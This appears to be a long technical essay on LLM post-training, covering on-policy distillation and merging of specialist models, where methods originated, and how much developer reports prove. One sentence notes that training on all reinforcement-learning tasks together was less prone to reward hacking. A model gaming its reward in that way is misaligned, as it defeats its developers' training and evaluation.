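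The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the forward version uses the teacher's. A token that the student writes 30% of the time and the teacher 0.1% of the time adds 1.71 to the reverse sum but almost nothing to the forward one. The reverse version therefore strongly discourages text the teacher would hardly ever write, while the forward version mainly pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write.

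Like on-policy distillation, SFT on the teacher's answers trains every token, but it is off-policy. GRPO is on-policy, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage and needs several scored answers per prompt. On-policy distillation doesn't require checking the answer, and one answer per prompt is enough. Nvidia tried using more answers per prompt and found no benefit. The method mainly requires a teacher that is better than the student at the task and whose token probabilities the developer can read.

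### From small students to Qwen3

Both original methods date from June 2023. *MiniLLM*, by Gu, Dong and colleagues, trained students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters. A small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write, so *MiniLLM* used the reverse KL divergence so that the student would concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues at Google, can mix the student's own text with text from a fixed dataset and works with several divergences. Its T5 students had fewer than a billion parameters and learned to summarize, translate and solve grade-school math problems.

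Alibaba used on-policy distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025, after first fine-tuning them on answers from its larger ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares two ways to train the 8-billion-parameter model further, starting from the 55.0% it scored on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800, about a tenth as many. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but Alibaba was going to train its large models anyway.

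The American company Thinking Machines Lab replicated the result in October 2025. It fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model of the same size on 400,000 examples, then used distillation to raise its AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from smaller runs, the company estimated that SFT would need about two million examples to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia cite this work in their accounts of much larger models.

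### Merging specialists

Those developers had a different problem, which was that training one model by reinforcement learning on every kind of task at once can make it worse in one area as it improves in another. Each task also gets a smaller share of every batch as the number of tasks grows. Training separate specialists avoids this, but the developer then has to combine them.

Xiaomi's answer for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, was multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student answers prompts from every area, and each answer goes to the specialist for that area, which supplies the token probabilities. Where Xiaomi had no better specialist, a frozen copy of the student served as the teacher. Xiaomi by default also added an ordinary outcome-based advantage, such as GRPO's, to the distillation signal. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores, among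 others:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
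| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

Xiaomi's own table contradicts its claim that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". The student matched its teachers in mathematics and programming, but on BrowseComp it gained only 2.9 points and ended 6.3 below its teacher. Its score fell in creative writing and rose on hard prompts. The teacher in both areas was a frozen copy of the student, so these changes must have come from training in other areas, from the outcome reward, or from chance.

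For V4, DeepSeek replaced V3.2's final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* says this practically avoids the performance losses that merging weights or mixed reinforcement learning often causes, but its account of this stage includes no comparison to support the claim.

Moonshot seems to have made the same change. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on Moonshot's full report, also titled *Kimi K3*, this training produced nine specialists, divided by domain and effort, which Moonshot then merged by on-policy distillation.

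### How it compares with other ways of merging

The best controlled test is *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi and Peking University. The team started from a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and trained one specialist each for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They then tried several ways of combining the three skills in one model. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the starting model and each specialist that the combined model closed.

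| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas at once | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
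| On-policy distillation | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

Distillation came first on average, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning was small. In raw scores, it led by about 0.2 points on two years of AIME problems, 1.1 on the instruction tests and 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of eight tasks out of 500, each attempted once.

The difference in speed was much larger. Distillation reached the specialists' level after about 25,000 samples for instruction following and 30,000 for software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each area to come close. However, training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 samples, so the whole procedure didn't use fewer samples.

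A developer may still prefer it because teams can work in parallel with their own settings, and if one specialist's run fails, only that run has to restart. Merging adds little delay because the teachers can process finished answers while the student is still writing others.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the process. They trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the merged model and distilled them back into it, which raised the average share of the original gap closed from 94% to 99%.

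Ma and colleagues' test at 309 billion parameters adds only limited evidence, because it uses MiMo-V2-Flash again and gives the same scores as Xiaomi's report wherever the two tables overlap. They list only areas whose teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, so BrowseComp and creative writing are missing. They add IFBench, an instruction-following test, where the student improved from 55.4 to 66.7 and its teacher scored 68.9. They tried no other merging method at this size.

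### When the teacher is too different

A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Ma and colleagues repeated the 30-billion-parameter experiment with one change, replacing the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics but didn't descend from the student's checkpoint. At the start of training, the larger model's divergence from the student was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist.

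Distillation then made the student worse. With the sampled-token signal, its AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5% to 51.6%, and its entropy shrank during training. With a version that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training broke down around step 18 and the score ended at 0.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the student repeatedly writing text to which the teacher assigned low probability, so that it received mostly negative feedback.

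Nvidia ran into a similar problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and more than ten teachers. Its teams had developed the student and teachers in parallel, often with different SFT data, and a straightforward merge gave poor results. To remedy this, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a very light round of SFT on the teacher's kind of data before distillation. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the student scored 28.9 at first, 35.3 after distillation without this warmup and 46.7 with it, close to the teacher's 49.5. On BrowseComp, the warmup raised the score from 33.0 to 44.4. Nvidia gives no scores for the warmup alone, so part of these gains could come directly from the SFT rather than from better distillation.

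This also makes sense of the Qwen3 result, where Alibaba's small models learned well from much larger teachers after SFT on those teachers' answers. It may also explain MiMo's weak result on BrowseComp, because the specialist for that benchmark was the only one in Xiaomi's table produced by SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

Nvidia distilled in two rounds, and between them it trained some new teachers from the student. The last column shows how much of its gap to the teacher the student closed.

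| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On Terminal Bench, where an agent works at a command line, the student scored higher than its teacher. Nvidia suspects that skills from the office-work teacher helped. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, barely changed, and the warmup made almost no difference to them. The reasoning teacher had been trained on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student had never seen. A teacher only evaluates what the student writes, so it can't reinforce a correct approach that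 the student almost never starts. GRPO has the same limitation on problems the model never solves.

### One token or the whole vocabulary

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. In the three-token example, the sampled-token signal is +0.47 half the time and −1.39 four times in ten, so any one sample is a poor estimate of the average. DeepSeek believes this noise often makes training unstable, and for V4 it computed the divergence over the full vocabulary.

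That takes a lot of engineering. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer has a billion teacher probabilities. DeepSeek stores the output of the teacher's last internal layer instead and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so only one teacher's output layer has to be in memory at a time.

Comparing only the teacher's top k tokens is a compromise that uses fewer resources, but truncating the sum creates a problem. Each listed token contributes student · log(student/teacher), which is lowest when the student's probability is about 37% of the teacher's rather than when the two match. The student could therefore reduce the loss by moving probability to tokens off the list. Ma and colleagues add teacher − student to each term, which puts the minimum back where the probabilities are equal. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes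 another solution, used to merge four teachers, which keeps the teacher's top 32 tokens and treats all the others as a single extra token. It also uses the forward divergence, so on-policy distillation doesn't require the reverse one.

In Ma and colleagues' comparison with closely related teachers, the sampled-token version closed 94% of the gap and the top-64 version 91%, which they treat as about equal. Training was smooth with both. They used 2,048 answers per update and limited the advantage to between -5 and 5, which may have limited the noise. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports merging seven specialists using only sampled tokens, although the software could handle full distributions.

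Nvidia's results conflict more strongly with DeepSeek's. In preliminary experiments for Nemotron 3 Ultra, matching the top k tokens or the full vocabulary did consistently worse than using only the sampled tokens on some agent tests, including Terminal Bench. Nvidia guesses that a teacher's full distribution becomes unreliable on text the teacher would never have written, and that copying all of it amplifies the errors. The collapse in Ma and colleagues' experiment fits that explanation. But DeepSeek's specialists also each had their own SFT data, and DeepSeek reports more stable training with the full vocabulary, so differences between teacher and student probably don't fully explain the conflicting results.

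Student size could also matter. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) found top-k matching better overall for a student with 0.8 billion parameters that learned to read documents from teachers with 4 billion. A small model may need the teacher's ranking of several alternatives. DeepSeek gives no measurements for its choice, and Nvidia gives none for these variants. Of the three, only Ma and colleagues published scores for their test, which used a model far smaller than either company's.

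### Nemotron 3.5 and the models without it

For its next model, Nvidia removed much of the mismatch in advance. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the teachers for the 120-billion-parameter Super started from the same checkpoint as the student. Distillation took only 30 steps in the first stage and 40 in the second. Some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so Nvidia trained the skills that improve quickly in the first stage and the slower ones, mainly chat and vision, in the second. In the second stage it also used a frozen copy of the student to preserve the earlier gains.

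The second stage also replaced the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the ordinary advantage is −5.99. The mixture's probability is 0.32, which reduces the advantage to −0.22. The advantage can't fall much below that, however low the teacher's probability is. Nvidia reports that this stabilized training once the student had been distilled from one set of teachers.

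The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, skipped on-policy distillation and used only SFT and reinforcement learning. Nvidia had earlier trained its base model to match a larger model's probabilities on a trillion tokens, but these came from existing text rather than the base model's own output. Microsoft didn't use on-policy distillation for MAI-Thinking-1 either, and instead trained it on solutions written by its specialists. That approach did worst on software tasks in Ma and colleagues' test, but Microsoft followed it with more reinforcement learning, and Ma and colleagues did not.

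## Which methods came from universities and which from companies

Most of the main post-training methods started in company laboratories, often with university co-authors. DPO is the clearest exception. But the institutions listed on a paper are only a rough guide to where an idea came from, and a worse guide to why a developer adopted it.

### First papers and first uses

The table lists an early major paper for each method and the first known account of its use in a leading model. For RLHF with PPO, it lists a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, which Rafailov and colleagues treat as the source of the standard pipeline. Model sizes are the parameter counts of the largest model trained with the method in each paper.

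| Method | First major paper | Institutions | Largest model | First documented use | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | OpenAI | 0.8 billion | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 30 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Zelikman and colleagues, March 2022 | Stanford, Google (joint) | 6 billion | Llama 2, July 2023 | 16 |
| Process reward models | Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | DeepMind | 70 billion | Llama 3, July 2024 | 20 |
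| Constitutional AI | Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | Anthropic | 52 billion | Claude, May 2023 | 5 |
| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues, May 2023 | Stanford, CZ Biohub | 6 billion | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, December 2023 | 7 |
| On-policy distillation | *MiniLLM*, June 2023 | Tsinghua, Microsoft (joint) | 7 billion | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 | 30 |
| RLAIF | Lee and colleagues, September 2023 | Google | PaLM 2, size unpublished | GPT-4, March 2023 | −6 |
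| GRPO | Shao and colleagues, February 2024 | DeepSeek, Tsinghua, Peking University (joint) | 7 billion | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 |

Four of the eight papers came from companies alone and three from companies and universities together. Only the DPO paper, from Stanford and the nonprofit CZ Biohub, had no company affiliation. Even so, the Stanford team started from the objective OpenAI had used, took its dialogue data from Anthropic and used GPT-4 as a judge.

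RLAIF has a negative lag because Google tested an existing practice in its paper. Anthropic had introduced the term in the Constitutional AI paper, and OpenAI had used a model's judgments as rewards for GPT-4.

GRPO and Constitutional AI had the shortest positive lags between publication and adoption, and in both cases the company that published the method was also the first to use it. DeepSeek took GRPO from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 236-billion-parameter one in three months. But in-house methods weren't always adopted quickly. OpenAI took 30 months to get from its first RLHF experiment to InstructGPT, while DPO moved from Stanford to Mistral in seven months.

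Demand for a method probably explains more of the delay in its adoption than whether it came from a university or a company. When DPO appeared, many groups already wanted to train on preferences and couldn't get PPO to work. On-policy distillation was available for two and a half years before Xiaomi used it to merge specialist models, which became a pressing need only once developers were running reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

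The lags also depend on the chosen start and end points. OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from human preferences in 2017, on video games and simulated robots, and counting from that work would give RLHF a lag of nearly five years. Counting to Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models would shorten the lag for on-policy distillation to 22 months, and Google used the method even earlier, for its small Gemma 2 models.

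### What universities added to existing methods

University researchers also simplified methods, found flaws in them, reproduced company results in the open and built public datasets.

SimPO, from the University of Virginia and Princeton, simplified preference training by removing the reference model. Ai2 adopted only SimPO's length normalization.

The best example of finding flaws is Dr. GRPO, by researchers at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore. They showed how two divisions in GRPO's formula bias training, and DeepSeek later dropped one of them. Much of the work was analyzing the formula, and a university group can do that and test the results on a small model.

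Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Tsinghua University and the company StepFun, appeared on February 18, 2025, four weeks after R1. Lambert calls it the first public dataset and code for this kind of reinforcement learning on a base model. The team also released the weights, and at the end of March expanded the dataset to 129,000 problems. Other groups could inspect and change a working version of the procedure, which DeepSeek had described without releasing its training data.

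OpenThoughts 3, a dataset from a collaboration of universities and companies, followed in June 2025. It contains 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science, and the team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to decide how to build it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it with SFT alone reasoned well. However, the public dataset depended on a company's model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, to generate its solutions.

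Three of these four projects also had company co-authors. A university group can run some post-training experiments by itself. Ai2's final reinforcement learning run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 65 hours on eight processors, while the run for the 405-billion-parameter version took 46 hours on 256. Human preference data can be a bigger obstacle. In his book on RLHF, Lambert estimates that it requires a budget of $100,000 to $1 million, more than open groups could afford.

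### Naming a practice that already existed

Giving reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a single date of invention would be misleading. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, introduced the name in the Tülu 3 paper of November 2024. Lambert and colleagues, some of whom were also at the University of Washington, called the method novel in that paper. A month later, DeepSeek described using much the same method to train V3, but didn't use the name.

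In the Interconnects podcast, Lambert calls Ai2's and DeepSeek's recipes remarkably similar and says Ai2's paper wasn't out when DeepSeek did this work, so the two groups seem to have arrived at the practice independently. OpenAI may have been ahead of both. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and said it had trained the model to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the rewards.

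Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods such as STaR, or of reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its code runs correctly. They also cite a 2024 study that had already applied the same principle to mathematics. Their contribution was to use RLVR for several kinds of task, including following precise instructions, as one stage in training a general-purpose model.

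Ai2's work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was a real contribution, and a shared name made the practice easier to discuss. But tracing its adoption by searching for "RLVR" would wrongly credit Ai2 with starting something that DeepSeek was already doing.

Teams in this field often do similar work at nearly the same time. *MiniLLM* and Google's version of on-policy distillation came out in the same month. DeepSeek and Cohere also published their arguments for dropping PPO's value network in the same month as each other. Geng and Lambert say that Hugging Face's preference data for SmolLM3 "converged" with Ai2's for Olmo 3, which leaves open whether either team influenced the other.

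### People and citations

The distinction between university and company methods is less useful when the same people work in both places. Calling GRPO purely one or the other would be misleading, because three of the four core contributors to its paper did the work as interns at DeepSeek, one from Tsinghua and two from Peking University. One of these interns, Peiyi Wang, had been the first author of *Math-Shepherd* two months earlier.

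*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes experts as constantly moving back and forth between universities and company laboratories. They take ideas with them; Scott Geng, for example, studied delta learning as a research problem and then helped build it into Olmo 3.

Citations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. When DeepSeek credited Constitutional AI for the way V3 judges its own answers, it acknowledged a similar idea, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek got the idea from the paper or would have done the same without it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that large laboratories still follow the academic literature, so influence is plausible in many such cases, though hard to prove in any one.

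A developer may also have used a method before anyone published it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives two reasons why companies leave research unpublished: publishing could help competitors, and writing a paper takes work. Both reasons apply to post-training. The table shows Llama 2 as the first leading model to use rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but OpenAI had already fine-tuned some GPT-3 models on samples that human raters had given top marks. It disclosed this in a brief note in its documentation, which a search of research papers would miss.

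GRPO's comparison of answers within a group resembles a method that researchers at the University of Amsterdam described in 2019. If the table went back that far, it would credit a university with GRPO's central idea.

### What published counts cover

None of the available studies traces where the post-training methods of recent leading models came from. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) comes closest. It lists the innovations used in the ten largest documented language models and the company responsible for each. Google's innovations were adopted most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. Google, OpenAI and Meta were responsible for most of the innovations.

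The study's list includes instruction tuning, which it credits to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, but mainly covers pretraining and model architecture. The study also aims to compare companies with one another, not with universities. It counts only models documented before June 1, 2023, days after the DPO paper appeared, so it misses nearly all the adoption discussed here.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and labels 7 of them academic. It excludes post-training, and it gives each innovation only one label, which hides joint work. For example, it labels LLM.int8(), a method for running models at lower numerical precision, as industry, although the method's first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington.

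Barnett's figures suggest that a lack of hardware doesn't fully explain the small university share. About half of the innovations would have been possible with at most eight Nvidia H100 processors. But he could count only published experiments, and a company can also pay for many failed attempts.

Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he attributed to DeepSeek-V3. He notes that this may reflect citation bias, since developers are more likely to cite their own work. It could equally reflect a real preference for methods that a developer's staff already understand and its software already supports, and citation counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

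Broader studies find a similar tendency. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers. The preference was small, about 2%. The data end in 2022 and leave out NeurIPS, which published both the InstructGPT and DPO papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) also reports that industry papers favor industry sources, and suggests that researchers whose work requires a lot of compute may give less attention to academic innovations.

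### Whether origin predicts success

Eight methods are too few to show whether university methods fared better or worse than the others. Only one of them, DPO, came from a university. Even if DPO were the only success or the only failure, that would be weak evidence, because a method picked at random would have a one-in-eight chance of being DPO.

Counting the joint papers as university work gives two groups of four. The record is much more mixed than a clean split in which all four university methods succeeded and all four company methods failed, which would occur by chance in only 1 in 70 random divisions. Anthropic still uses methods derived from Constitutional AI, a company invention, while DPO, a university method, has become rare in leading recipes. Developers largely gave up process reward models as a training reward, but Meta found them useful for filtering data, so whether a method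 counts as a success can depend on what it is used for.

Another problem is that the table includes only methods that a leading developer used, though researchers proposed many others. Among those that changed DPO's loss, IPO came from Google DeepMind, ORPO from the Korean university KAIST, KTO from Stanford and the company Contextual AI, and SimPO from two universities. None of these four became standard.

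A fair test would follow every method proposed in a given year, including those that developers tried and rejected. Companies rarely publish those failures. DeepSeek's account of why it gave up on process reward models for R1 is an exception.

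## What developer reports can and cannot show

Outsiders learn how a company post-trained a frontier model mostly from that company. The company's report is good evidence that it used a method, but usually much weaker evidence that the method helped, and even weaker evidence that the method beat the alternatives.

### Five grades of evidence

From weakest to strongest, the evidence for a method can take five forms:

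1. A developer names the method.
2. The developer also gives the settings.
3. The developer compares the method with an alternative on a small model.
4. The developer makes such a comparison on the full-size model.
5. An independent developer finds the same result.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) is an example of the first. Moonshot trained the model with RL on visual tasks and used the resulting solutions for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which the paper says gave later stages richer material. Moonshot doesn't say how many answers it sampled, how it chose among them or how much the step helped.

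The Chinese developer Z.ai gives far more detail in *GLM-5* (2026). It used GRPO with IcePop, which limits the mismatch between the generation and training programs. IcePop drops a token if the training program gives it more than twice or less than half the probability that the generation program does. Z.ai also reports using groups of 32 answers, no KL penalty, and DAPO's clipping band of 0.8 to 1.28.

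Another group could copy much of this setup, but the settings don't show which parts mattered, and some may have had no effect. For example, Z.ai describes the training as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, the clipping did nothing, as in DeepSeekMath.

For its previous generation of models, Z.ai ran comparisons on a smaller experimental model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that allowing answers of up to 64,000 tokens from the start of RL worked better than raising the limit in stages. The shorter early stages made the model lose some of its ability to write long answers, which it never fully regained. But Z.ai's SFT had already taught the model to write answers of that length, so the result may not apply to a model without such training. Nvidia, however, raised the limit from 49,000 to 64,000 tokens during RL for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

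Nvidia compared RL and SFT on the full-size *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which has 30 billion parameters. It started RL with verifiable rewards from a checkpoint trained for about three passes over the SFT data. After fairly short RL training, the model matched or beat a much more heavily fine-tuned SFT model in every area tested. This makes it unlikely that RL helped only because SFT had stopped too early.

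*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a later experiment that applied RL to a model with 120 billion parameters, using five datasets from the data company Surge AI separately. Training on questions about business documents raised the score on a test called GDP.pdf from 10.4% to 24.2%. Using one dataset at a time makes the source of the gain much clearer than in an ordinary model release. However, Surge AI also built four of the twelve main benchmarks.

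Independent confirmation is rarer. MiniMax traced a stalled RL run to low numerical precision in the model's output layer, and Meta later found that raising the precision there produced large gains in a different model. Meta knew what to try, but it ran its own test and had no stake in MiniMax's result.

### Reasons to adopt a method that isn't better

Developers sometimes knowingly accept a less accurate method because the exact one is impractical. While an agent works on a long task, Z.ai's system may update the model several times, so different parts of one attempt come from different versions. Correcting for this exactly would require keeping many old versions. For GLM-5, Z.ai instead used the probabilities it had saved during generation and accepted some bias.

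Nvidia made a similar trade-off for Nemotron 3 Super's agent training. SFT on recorded attempts takes little compute but often harms other skills, while full RL needs new attempts in a complex environment for every update. Nvidia adopted PivotRL, which reuses the recorded attempts and trains on the turns where the model's next action is uncertain. Adopting it was a sensible way to save compute, but doesn't show that PivotRL produces a better model than full RL would.

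A developer's organization also limits which recipes it can run. On the Interconnects podcast, Lambert says complicated post-training means "wrangling an org chart". For Olmo 3, Ai2 added reasoning to its existing three-stage recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek-R1's. Lambert thinks this was easier but left less room for later improvement, although he isn't sure R1's approach would have helped models as small as Olmo's. He thinks the organization strongly influences the recipe, but says papers never discuss this very explicitly. Readers can therefore mistake a recipe that suits a particular staff for the best one.

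Timbers suspects that fashion matters too, citing RLHF as an example. Nvidia ended Nemotron 3 Super's reinforcement learning with a separate RLHF stage when most leading developers no longer had one. For this stage, Nvidia trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B into a generative reward model that follows written principles, using human preference data that included votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

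Timbers says Nvidia saw "pretty massive gains" from the stage. Nvidia's paper *Nemotron 3 Super* lists the stage's aims, such as better instruction following and interaction quality, but gives no scores from before and after it. Even such scores would miss part of the effect of human preferences, because Nvidia had already used the reward model throughout the main RL stage.

Z.ai also still used human preferences in the last stage for GLM-4.5, which combined a reward model trained on human comparisons with AI feedback and fixed rules. Developers may therefore have changed whether they give RLHF its own stage more than whether they use it at all. Nvidia used RLHF again for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), which suggests that it found the method worthwhile. But this isn't independent confirmation, since the same company was reusing the reward model it had built for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

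It is also hard to credit one method when a new model changes many things at once. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all RL tasks together was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than the separate stages Nvidia had used before. But Nvidia was comparing against its earlier models, which also differed in other ways. The accompanying curves show scores rising during a run on all the tasks, but they don't include a staged run for comparison.

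Nvidia's later experience with Nemotron 3 Super supports the claim more directly. Training on one kind of task at a time caused severe declines on other tests, though Nvidia's description of the stage gives no figures for them. In the Surge AI experiment, however, training Nemotron 3.5 Super only on PDF questions raised its score by 8 points on AutomationBench, whose tasks include reading spreadsheets. That doesn't rule out losses on other tests, and the experiment used adapters, small sets of added weights that may disturb the model less.

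### Two opposite temperature schedules

A developer's choice can be weak evidence of what works best, as with the sampling temperature used during RL. If only two tokens are possible, and the less likely one appears 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, it appears about 9% of the time at 0.6 and 27% at 1.4. A higher temperature gives more varied answers to learn from, but also more bad ones.

The reports on the predecessors of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 describe opposite temperature schedules, which Timbers attributes to K2.5 and GLM-5 themselves. The post-training sections for the two newer models don't describe a schedule. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot recommends starting with a high temperature for tasks such as creative writing and complex reasoning, so that the model finds good strategies, and then lowering it to make answers more reliable.

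Z.ai did the reverse for GLM-4.5, raising the temperature to restore variety when the average reward leveled off. To avoid raising it too far, the company regularly tested the model at a range of temperatures and chose the highest one that kept performance within 1% of the best result.

Neither developer shows how much its temperature schedule helped. Moonshot gives no comparison in its description of the method. Z.ai says it tested its strategies on a smaller model, but the curves it presents cover problem difficulty, answer length, the loss and the data, not temperature.

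Both schedules may have worked, because the right temperature depends on how predictable the model already is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) recommends choosing a temperature that keeps entropy at about 0.3. In its experiments, a model trained at a temperature of 0.6 started with an entropy of about 0.15 and explored too little. At a temperature of 1.0, entropy started at about 0.4, and early rewards were 3% to 4% lower than at 0.85. By this rule, a model that is too predictable at the start needs a higher temperature early, while one that becomes too predictable during training needs it later. Moonshot and Z.ai also trained on different mixtures of tasks.

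The order may not be the most important choice. *TGRL* (2026) samples answers to each prompt at both a low and a high temperature, then uses the difference in reward to estimate how much the extra exploration helped. A developer that copied either company's schedule without measuring its own model's entropy could easily make its training worse.

### Reasons to drop a method that works

A method can fail because of a flaw in the software around it. GLM-5 uses sparse attention, in which each new token draws on only the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Some fast programs for choosing those tokens can choose differently given the same input. When Z.ai used them, RL training broke down within a few steps and entropy fell sharply. A slightly slower program that always makes the same choice for the same input fixed the problem. A developer that hadn't found the cause might have concluded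 that GRPO doesn't work with sparse attention.

A good method can also become unnecessary when a substitute needs less compute. Z.ai ended GLM-5's training with on-policy distillation, using checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers to recover skills the model had lost. This stage needed only one answer per prompt, instead of GRPO's 32. DeepSeek also decided not to use process reward models for R1 partly because of the compute they required.

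Even experts can overlook a stage like this. Lambert says in the podcast that GLM-5 doesn't use on-policy distillation, but the episode's written notes mention it.

A developer's goal sometimes changes between models. In training Kimi K2, which answers without long reasoning, Moonshot cut off and penalized answers that exceeded a token budget, and it reports that this made answers much more efficient. It also wanted K2.5 to benefit from thinking longer, but found that models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens.

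The constant budget had worked for K2, but K2.5 had different requirements, so Moonshot replaced it with Toggle, which alternates between training with a budget and training without one. During the budget phase, the limit applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. On K2 Thinking, Moonshot's earlier reasoning model, Toggle shortened answers by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores.

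### How much one adoption should change a reader's mind

Suppose that developers adopt a better method 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they allow for all the other reasons to adopt a method. If a reader starts with even odds that a new method is better rather than merely equal, one adoption changes the probability to:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

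A controlled comparison can provide much stronger evidence. If a better method would show a clear lead in 80% of such tests, and a method that is only equally good would do so in 10%, one clear lead raises the probability that the method is better from 50% to 89%.

Selective publication can reverse the conclusion that several adoptions seem to support. Suppose ten developers consider the method and four announce that they have adopted it. Each adoption multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so four raise the probability to 84%. But if the other six tried the method and rejected it, each rejection multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, and the probability falls to 31%. Outsiders usually don't know whether the other six rejected the method, never tried it, or use it in closed models without saying so.

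Developers publish some disappointing results, often in passing. Nvidia mentions that longer RL for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt kept improving the model's coverage of tool-use tasks but not its official benchmark score, which depends on passing a threshold. The longer training would have looked like a success if Nvidia had reported only the coverage scores. Nvidia leaves open whether even longer training would have helped.

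Adoption by several developers is also weaker evidence when they copy one another. If three of the four developers simply copied the first, the four announcements together provide little more evidence than one, and the probability returns to about 60%.

Shared training data connects developers' results in a less visible way. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 3.7 million mathematics examples with answers from two DeepSeek models, and on chat answers from GLM-5, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Nvidia then trained the model with GRPO. Some of the model's success may have depended on ways of reasoning that DeepSeek's models had learned through GRPO, so Nvidia's result isn't a fully independent test of the algorithm.

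### What the benchmarks leave out

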